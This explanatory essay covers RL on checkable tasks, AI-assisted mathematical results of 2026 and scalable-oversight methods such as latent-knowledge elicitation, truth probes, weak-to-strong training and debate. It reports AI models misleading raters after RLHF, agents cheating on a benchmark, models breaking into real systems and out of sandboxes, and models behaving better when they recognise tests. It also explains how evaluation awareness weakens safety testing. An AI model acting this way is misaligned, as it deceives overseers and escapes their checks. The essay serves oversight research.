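In mathematics and programming, a program can often check a language model's work by comparing a numerical answer with the known one, running code against tests, or checking a formal proof line by line. Reinforcement learning can then reward the model for being right without anyone reading its work.

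One common method gives the model a problem and collects a group of attempts. Each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the attempt more or less likely in proportion to

rᵢ − r̄,

where r̄ is the group's average reward. If 8 of 128 attempts succeed, the average is 0.0625. Each success gets +0.9375 and each failure −0.0625, so the model shifts towards whatever the successful attempts did. The answer key doesn't contain the reasoning, so the model can find a method that no person has shown it.

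If all 128 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, which raises the question of whether it adds abilities or just makes existing ones more reliable.

Researchers often test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

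pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but given enough attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training produced no fundamentally new reasoning. They suggest that the models may explore too little, or that the models need to interact with an environment over many steps.

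Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. This may help explain the disagreement, since models have usually seen a lot of mathematics and code in pretraining. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the original model, using a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones.

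The two sides disagree more about words than about substance. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts the original model could produce any proof, just as AlphaGo Zero's initial random network could have played a perfect game by chance. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, with no chance to correct mistakes. It would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its reliability to 99 per cent per step, it will succeed 37 per cent of the time. One could call this sharpening, because each step was already within the model's reach, but in practice nobody could have got the proof out of the original model.

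Yue and colleagues give good evidence about the training methods of early 2025, but not of a permanent limit. Their result shows that a higher score after reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that a model has learned anything new.

### Three mathematical results from 2026

In the last few months of 2026, AI models solved several famous open problems. Unlike most test problems, these had no known answers beforehand.

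OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science (September 2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, which is about a hundred years of work for a single agent if all of them ran throughout. A computer has checked the proof, and checking it takes far less effort than finding it.

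People may have supplied part of the idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence of what models can find on their own, though no published document contained the proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge have since used AI heavily to prove that the speeds can become infinite with no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026).

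The second result concerns 3SUM, the problem of whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple programs take about n² steps for n numbers. Computer scientists had long hypothesized that no program could lower the exponent 2 by any fixed amount, and used this to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster either. In "Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...", Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) refuted this hypothesis with a method that has an exponent of 1.9992. For a billion numbers, that would save less than 2 per cent of the steps even if the method had no overheads, so the result's importance is theoretical.

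Vassilevska Williams explains in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. The people checking it knew the subject and had to understand the argument well enough to improve it. Felin and Holweg imagine a model in 1633 whose answers follow the majority against Galileo. The answers of a similar model would have supported the 3SUM hypothesis, because much of the literature on 3SUM builds on it. The Anthropic model instead produced a proof that the hypothesis is false, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many researchers agree with its conclusion.

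Anthropic's result of December 2026 settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays where it is. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, similarly, every well-behaved linear transformation of certain spaces with infinitely many dimensions maps some smaller part of the space, other than the zero point alone, into itself. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), reports that an internal model found a transformation for which no such part exists. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument in the five-page paper, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

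The human-ceiling argument concludes that a model can know only what its human data contains. These results contradict that conclusion if "contains" covers only what documents state. Someone could reply that the data also contains whatever follows from those statements, including these theorems, which follow from axioms that people wrote down. But then the data contains every theorem that anyone will ever prove from those axioms, so the limit excludes nothing in mathematics that people could hope to learn.

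### When the test is a laboratory

No proof checker can confirm that a new protein works. "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how OpenAI's general-purpose models designed proteins to bind to particular targets. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets.

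UA.News reports in "OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets" (November 2026) that about 11 per cent of the designs bound, or roughly one success for every eight failures in the terms Uzunoglu and colleagues use for discoveries. The models had produced a promising list, but nobody could tell which designs would bind until the laboratory tested them. A protein that binds isn't yet a medicine, and finding out whether it helps patients takes further tests that are slower and more expensive.

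Silver and Sutton expected this difference. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* suggests using feedback from the world, such as a user's heart rate, sleep and step count, to reward a system that helps the user get fitter. But they accept that progress that depends on physical experience can go no faster than the experiments, such as drug trials. A system can attempt a proof millions of times while one batch of cells grows.

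### How good the test has to be

A model can now produce knowledge that is absent from human data wherever a reliable test exists, so the main limit is now the test rather than the data. Tests differ a lot in how much they establish. A proof checker can very reliably verify that the steps follow, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Unit tests for software cover only the cases their writer thought of. They also pass copied answers, such as the published fixes that Microsoft AI's coding model could look up.

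Training makes such gaps more serious because it reinforces any behavior that passes the test. For example, a user's step count is a reasonable sign of fitness until a system is rewarded for raising it, because strapping the phone to a dog would also raise the count. A weak test may let through an occasional mistake when it is used once on a finished answer, but using it as a reward over millions of attempts will teach the model to make that mistake.

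H5, the premise that human raters reward only what they recognise as good, therefore fails for theorems and board games, where nobody has to recognise a good idea in advance. It still largely holds for questions such as whether a policy is wise or an essay is insightful, where the test is usually a person's opinion. It also largely holds for claims that overseers may have no reliable way to test, such as a model's account of its own aims.

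## How overseers try to check what they cannot verify themselves

A computer can check a proof, but nobody can look up whether a model would deceive its developers if it had something to gain. Most claims a model might make fall between these two. The table lists some claims, ordered roughly by how firmly overseers can check them.

| How overseers can check | Example of a claim | What can still go wrong |
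|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed | The formal statement may not mean what people intended |
| Later outcome | This borrower will repay the loan | The answer may come too late to be useful |
| Experiment | This protein binds to that target | The work is slow and may measure the wrong thing |
| Expert judgement | This law would have its intended effect | Experts can share a mistake, or a clever argument can mislead them |
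| Nothing available | This model has no hidden aims | A false answer may look exactly like a true one |

A claim can move up this order. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune, which astronomers first inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye, so nobody could confirm the inference until September 1846, when Johann Galle found the planet through a telescope about one degree from its calculated position.

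A claim can also become harder to check when the overseer is in a hurry. Checking an answer about a long story can take an afternoon of reading, so an overseer with three minutes mostly has to judge whether the answer sounds right.

For claims near the bottom of the table, overseers would like to use what the model has learned. To do that, they need a way to tell an honest report from a merely convincing one.

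### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that a person can't operate it, so an AI system does. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search program chooses the actions whose predicted footage would get the best rating.

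But the footage can be faked. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the problem, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The footage would still show the diamond in place, so the search program would rate a plan that allowed the theft as highly as one that kept the diamond safe. Extra cameras would help until the system found a plan that faked the footage from all of them.

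The predictor, however, probably has the missing information, because it has to take the photograph into account to predict what the camera will show after the thief's visit. This is latent knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a "reporter" to report this information. The reporter is an extra part of the model that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

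Developers can train the reporter only on questions that people can answer. They might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and penalise the reporter whenever it disagrees with the people watching. They would then hope that the reporter stays honest when a stronger AI does things that nobody can follow.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe and gives that answer.

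Suppose there are 10,000 training questions and people answer all of them correctly. Both reporters match every answer and get the same score, so training favours neither. Now suppose people get 50 of the answers wrong because some tampering fooled them. The translator's answers differ from theirs on those 50 questions and the simulator's never do, so training favours the simulator, which is the wrong reporter. The two reporters would give different answers only in a case like the photograph over the lens, where the translator would answer no and the simulator yes.

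### Two attempts to break the tie

One proposal has a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. She then labels the results, because she knows what she did. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will answer wrongly and lose points, while the translator will not.

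Christiano and colleagues reply that training might instead produce a simulator of a much more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws. This simulator would answer every question in the operator's dataset correctly. But if a more capable AI tampered with the camera using a physical effect that no person knows about, even the most thorough person would miss it, so the simulator would miss it too.

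Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. A simulator needs a model of how people reason about the whole scene, while a translator may only need to look up the diamond's position, so the penalty should favour the translator.

It might do the opposite if the predictor is very large. Such a predictor might track individual atoms and have no separate record of where the diamond is. The translator would then need rules for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, and these rules could get longer as the predictor gets more detailed. The simulator's model of how people reason stays the same size, so at some point the simulator would become simpler than the translator.

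Christiano and colleagues concede that the example with atoms isn't particularly realistic. They want a method that works however capable AI becomes, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe any possible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, which is much weaker than showing that it would fail in practice.

They also held a contest for better ideas. Astral Codex Ten reports that it drew 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes totaling $274,000. In April 2022 Xu wrote that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't found a fundamental obstacle. Nate Soares, also a researcher on AI risk, worried that if an AI's abilities grew suddenly, it might start to use concepts that the reporter could not translate, just when the answers mattered most.

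### A theorem about honest answers

In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues restated the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which things affect which, with separate symbols for chance events, decisions and rewards. In one example, a model has to judge whether a piece of code is correct. Let Y be whether the code really is correct, D the model's answer, E the verdict of the evaluator (a person or program), and U the reward. If the evaluator can't observe Y, there is no arrow from Y to U, so the reward can depend only on what the evaluator believes.

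The diagrams also separate truth from honesty. An answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, for every other possible answer y′,

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations),

where P stands for the model's own probabilities. A model can therefore be honest and wrong, like a weather forecaster who sincerely predicts sunshine on a day when it rains.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results that correspond to the flawed and the perfect labels in the vault. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that a model can learn, every model that performs as well as possible will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that imitates the evaluator, as long as the training method does not favor any of the models that perform equally well.

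The paper's title suggests a stronger result than the paper proves. The second theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't give the probability that a model will turn out dishonest. Actual training methods produce some solutions more readily than others that are equally good, and this bias might happen to favour honest models. The theorem also covers only methods that evaluate a model by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes the predictor that tracks atoms but has no concept of a diamond.

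### What happens when training rewards approval

If raters can't verify answers, a model might learn to satisfy them without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a "reward model" to predict people's ratings, then rewards the language model for high predicted ratings.

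One task was to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for one. The researchers used two reward models for this task, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and one on general ratings of chatbots. The other task was to write programs. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because the raters mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

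People then judged 250 answers from before this training and 250 from after it, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
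| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate than before. The trained model had learned to invent more plausible evidence about the stories and to write programs that were hard to read but passed the tests people usually tried. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, but made more mistakes. When the researchers instead rewarded answers that were actually correct, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

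However, the study has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the stories. They could reward an argument for sounding right, but could not check it against the text. The language model was given only the beginning of each story. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases this didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could do little but guess and then argue for its guess.

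Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, the full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, so there was no sign that the model was learning to score higher with the reward model while becoming less accurate. They didn't repeat the part with human raters or the other experiments.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because people with little time can't check long documents either, and that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts.

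The reply has some merit on uncheckable claims, because a reward model that isn't given the story is a fair stand-in for an overseer who can't verify the answer. But the language model couldn't verify most of its answers either, so the story experiments show it learning to bluff rather than to conceal what it knows, and they provide little evidence about ordinary training. The programming result is more reliable, although about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were cut off. Even the critics would be somewhat surprised if flaws of this kind explained most of the effect.

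*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives separate evidence that responses can win approval without being accurate. After training on human feedback, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses got the top rating for satisfaction. When tested as a shopping assistant, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements than before the training.

### Looking for truth inside the model

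Overseers might be able to do without raters by reading the model's internal numbers. The usual tool, called a probe, is a small program, often just a weighted sum, that learns to predict some property of a text from the numbers a model computes while processing it.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a probe that doesn't need to be told which statements are true. It takes a yes-or-no question and processes it twice, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no". Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions being true. Training reduces

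(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the total is 0.25. On ten sets of questions, the method got 71 per cent right on average, compared with 67 per cent when the researchers asked the models directly.

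The improvement was small, but it was interesting because no person had supplied any answers. However, truth isn't the only property that fits the formula. "A typical person would believe this" also tends to be true of exactly one of a statement and its negation. A probe that found this property would be another human simulator, and on questions people can answer, it would be just as accurate as a probe that had found the truth.

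Later tests have found more ordinary failures. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But when the researchers added "not" to the statements, probes on layers 4 to 10 systematically labelled the true ones false and the false ones true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann had already criticised truth probes for the same failure.

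*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether well-known probes by Marks and Tegmark do better than a program that is given only the wording of a statement. Some clearly do. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly judged about 97 per cent of Spanish–English translations, while the wording-only program correctly judged 49 per cent. This is good evidence that the probes had picked up something more general than vocabulary.

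But a probe trained only on statements that one number is larger than another was right about just 7 per cent of statements that one number is smaller than another. Presumably it had learned something like "the first number is bigger", which gives the wrong answer when the wording is reversed. A probe on a larger model was right about 55 per cent of them.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between five kinds of true and false statement, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on examples of every kind did well on all of them, so the model seems to carry a usable signal. But overseers would need labelled examples of every kind of lie they want to catch.

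Wen and colleagues had a similar problem with a probe that did no better than chance on their approval-trained model. Other researchers had used it to detect deliberately planted bad behaviour, with a near-perfect AUC of 0.993. If the model contained no information that an answer was wrong, the probe had nothing to detect. A probe can therefore fail because the method is bad or because the model lacks the information, and the overseer may not know which.

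When nobody knows the true answer, researchers can still check whether a probe's answers are consistent with each other and whether different probes agree. But a consistent set of common misconceptions would pass both tests. Researchers could learn more from questions that people used to get wrong, such as whether the 3SUM hypothesis is true. If a probe on a model trained before the hypothesis was refuted had labelled it false, the probe couldn't just have been reporting what experts believed. One such case might be luck, and even a hundred wouldn't show whether the probe works for questions about the model's own aims.

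### Weak teachers and strong students

Another approach is to train a capable model on people's labels, knowing they will be poor, and hope that the model becomes more accurate than the labels. Researchers study this by using a weak model in place of the human. The weak model labels some examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and the researchers measure how much better the stronger model performs than the weak one.

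They measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (strong − weak).

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "strong" is the stronger model's accuracy after training on true labels, and "student" is the stronger model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels. For example, if the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, the stronger model could reach 90 per cent, and the student gets 78 per cent, the PGR is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher.

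Burns and other colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 and showed that students could correct some of their teachers' mistakes without training on any true labels. The students did better if they had first trained on unlabelled text related to the task, which suggests that the teachers' labels partly brought out what the students had already learned.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses why this works and where it stops working. Training tends to find simple patterns first, so the student can often ignore the teacher's scattered mistakes, as in the denoising experiments with invented facts. If the teacher repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, such as preferring answers that flatter the user, that mistake is also a simple pattern, so the student learns it too.

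Some researchers propose telling the model, in each training example, how reliable its evaluator is. In one experiment, a model checked users' answers to simple sums, but the reward partly depended on agreeing with the user. Each prompt stated how easily swayed the evaluator was. When the researchers later told the model that it faced a strict evaluator, it wrongly agreed with users 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without such labels. Three of the nine training runs did not show the improvement. The method also requires overseers to know how their judgement is flawed, which is hard when they can't check the answers.

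The highest weak-to-strong scores of 2026 came from AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chatbot conversations and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours and reached 0.97. The teacher was an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. On other tasks, the agents' best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the programming results worse.

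Another of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, used the kind of truth probe that Burns and colleagues introduced. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the method gave more weight to examples on which the probe and the weak teacher agreed. It then rewarded the student for being confident and for making the same choice when the two options were swapped. None of this requires true labels, but the student would earn the same reward for a confident, consistent mistake.

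These results are impressive, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the right answers and sent back a score. So although they had no true labels for training, they used thousands of true answers to help them choose between methods. Some also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic caught this because people could inspect the method and compare its results with known answers. When the company tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its usual training system, it found no significant improvement.

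An overseer can't calculate the PGR for questions that nobody can answer, because all three accuracies in the formula require true answers. A high PGR on questions with known answers shows that a strong model can sometimes recover a skill from bad labels. Whether it would recover the truth from people's labels depends on how similar people's mistakes are to those of a weak model.

There is some reason to expect a difference. People's mistakes are often systematic, and pretraining data is full of them, so a strong model could learn to reproduce them very well. Friedl and colleagues prove that in this situation the best-performing model imitates its evaluator. A model may also behave differently if it suspects a question is part of a test.

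### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model. The proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Suppose an argument has a thousand steps and one is false. The judge can't check all thousand, but the opponent can point out the false one, so the judge only has to check that step.

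*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal versions of debate need only a few human judgements to catch a false claim. These guarantees assume that an efficient algorithm does the checking, whereas a person may make mistakes. A dishonest debater might also make a persuasive argument that is too tangled for the judge to evaluate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem and have proposed more elaborate forms of debate to deal with it.

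In early trials of debate, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. Debate helped, but it helped less when the judge could read the story too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this to mean that part of the benefit came from finding relevant passages rather than from better checking.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial with people. The whole project involved 507 participants, who judged claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for roughly half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6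 per cent after it. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer and the judges could ask it questions.

The gain is encouraging, but random guessing would have been right half the time. Groups of judges whose votes were weighted by confidence did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that fall could have been chance.

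One finding relevant to Irving's assumption is that, in groups of copies of the same AI judge, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than a wrong minority corrected itself. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. So a lie isn't always at a disadvantage, even when both sides have the same abilities.

Elasky and colleagues tested a version of debate in which one model proposes an answer and another decides whether to criticise it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with answers a computer could mark. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic made the judge's verdicts substantially more accurate. The judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones.

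In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. Those critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it seems sensible to find out whether the critic knows more than the judge, and whether the judge will check the critic's claims, before relying on debate. Rounds of argument after the first criticism added no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be a substitute that takes less computation.

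Training models through debate tests the method more severely than using it once, because a debater can learn during training what persuades a particular judge. Carro and colleagues review two studies from 2026. In one, models trained with debate exploited flawed rewards less than models trained with a standard method. In the other, debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

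All of these trials used questions with known answers, which the researchers hid from the judges. A success shows that debate can help a judge who doesn't know the answer if the debaters can support it with something the judge can check. For example, a judge can run a disputed line of code. Debaters may not be able to offer checkable evidence about a model's hidden aims, and if they are two copies of the same model, both might have reasons to leave that evidence out.

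Debate may also miss knowledge that a model can use but can't explain. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods work perfectly, and that honest AI assistants help people learn science much faster than before. Even then, they think debate could miss some knowledge, because training a model to predict may be a more efficient way to acquire it than working it out in terms that people understand. Their example is a successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more resources than training one that only predicts the shape. A laboratory could check the predicted shape. But if the vault's predictor used such knowledge to tamper with a camera, even honest debaters might be unable to tell the judge what had happened to the diamond.

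## What the question changes in scenarios of AI risk

Only some scenarios of AI catastrophe require a model to know things that no person knows. Inventing a new kind of weapon requires such knowledge, but helping thousands of criminals use well-known hacking techniques does not. For each scenario, we can ask whether human data contains the necessary knowledge and whether overseers would notice that a model had it.

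| Knowledge the scenario needs | Example | Does human data supply it? | Would overseers notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills that people already have | Breaking into poorly protected computers | Yes | They can test for the skill, but may miss some uses of it |
| How developers train and test the model | Telling a test from real use | Partly, and the prompt supplies clues | Sometimes, from the model's written reasoning or internal numbers |
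| New results from reasoning | A weakness in a method of encryption | Not directly, but known mathematics may imply it | Probably, if they look for it or the model reports it |
| New facts about the physical world | How an untested substance behaves | Often not, if nobody has done the experiment | Often, because experiments take time, equipment and materials |

### Skills that people already have

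According to the human-ceiling argument, a model can know no more than humans do. Even if that were true, a model could still threaten hospitals, because humans already know how to break into hospital computers. Skilled attackers are scarce and can each work on only a few targets at once, whereas someone could run as many copies of a model as they were willing to pay for.

An AI system may also make fewer mistakes. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which did some of the same things its programmers did when they played, but much faster and more accurately. Small differences in accuracy matter a lot in long tasks. Someone who gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 36 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, that rises to about 95 per cent.

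In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the signatories expect AI to make sophisticated hacking cheaper and available to more attackers. Some signatories have a commercial interest in this warning. Anthropic, for example, sells a service that scans code for security flaws.

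But there is also evidence from tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 security flaws that people had already published. The company's Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3 per cent. Even a perfect score would not have exceeded what humans collectively know, but few people could find over 1,600 flaws in other people's software.

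Anthropic's precautions don't depend on new knowledge either. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, finds no indication that the model can develop novel offensive hacking capabilities. Anthropic still widened its safety margin against attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, because of what the model could already do. Filtering the training data might help with some dangerous subjects, but it is hard to see how a developer could remove knowledge of hacking without also removing knowledge of programming.

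Overseers can find out that a model has these skills by testing it, but they may not notice every time it uses them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

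Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth case in August, about seven months after it happened. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This second search found the same four cases and no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years.

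OpenAI had a similar problem with the agents that attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July, and later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In cases like these, overseers could understand each step if they looked at it in time.

### Knowing when a test is a test

To behave differently in tests, a model needs to know that developers test models and to recognise when it is being tested. A model can learn the first from human data, since developers publish descriptions of their tests and other people discuss them at length. No training document states whether a particular conversation is a test, but the conversation may contain clues. Guessing from these clues doesn't require superhuman intelligence, since shop assistants can often spot mystery shoppers.

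Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of test runs.

Anthropic used a narrower measure, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored high in 43 per cent of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent, and the earlier Opus 5 in 32 per cent.

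Mythos 5.2 also behaved well in most of Anthropic's tests, and the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Pogorelec reports that one test placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what they can reach. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the older Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

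A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is harmful, and that a harmful model misbehaves with probability b in any test it takes for real. If it recognises a share a of its tests and behaves well in those, it passes n tests with probability

(1 − (1 − a)b)ⁿ.

Suppose we start with a 10 per cent estimate that a model is harmful, and we give it ten tests. Assume that a harmless model always passes, and that a harmful model passes every test it recognises and has a 50 per cent chance of passing each of the others. If a harmful model never recognises a test, it has about a one in a thousand chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce our estimate to about 0.01 per cent. If it recognises 96 per cent of tests, it has an 82 per cent chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce our estimate only to about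 8.3 per cent.

This is close to a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not reach the right answer or act on it. It might also suspect a test in ordinary use. A model that always suspected a test, and behaved well whenever it did, would behave well everywhere. Tests lose their value when the model can tell them apart from real use, and the 96 per cent figure doesn't show how well Mythos 5.2 can do that.

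peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a small experiment on the effect of this knowledge. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In an environment designed to tempt models to cheat, it took a shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and these figures come from one environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative. It is still a worrying result, because the model behaved better when it had been told about the test.

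Anthropic could run such comparisons on a larger scale. cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness of tests changes the model's behaviour, or even whether the effect is good or bad. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the models that followed Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they knew about the evaluation. Both explanations fit the same results, so to tell them apart, someone has to change what the model believes about its situation and see how it behaves.

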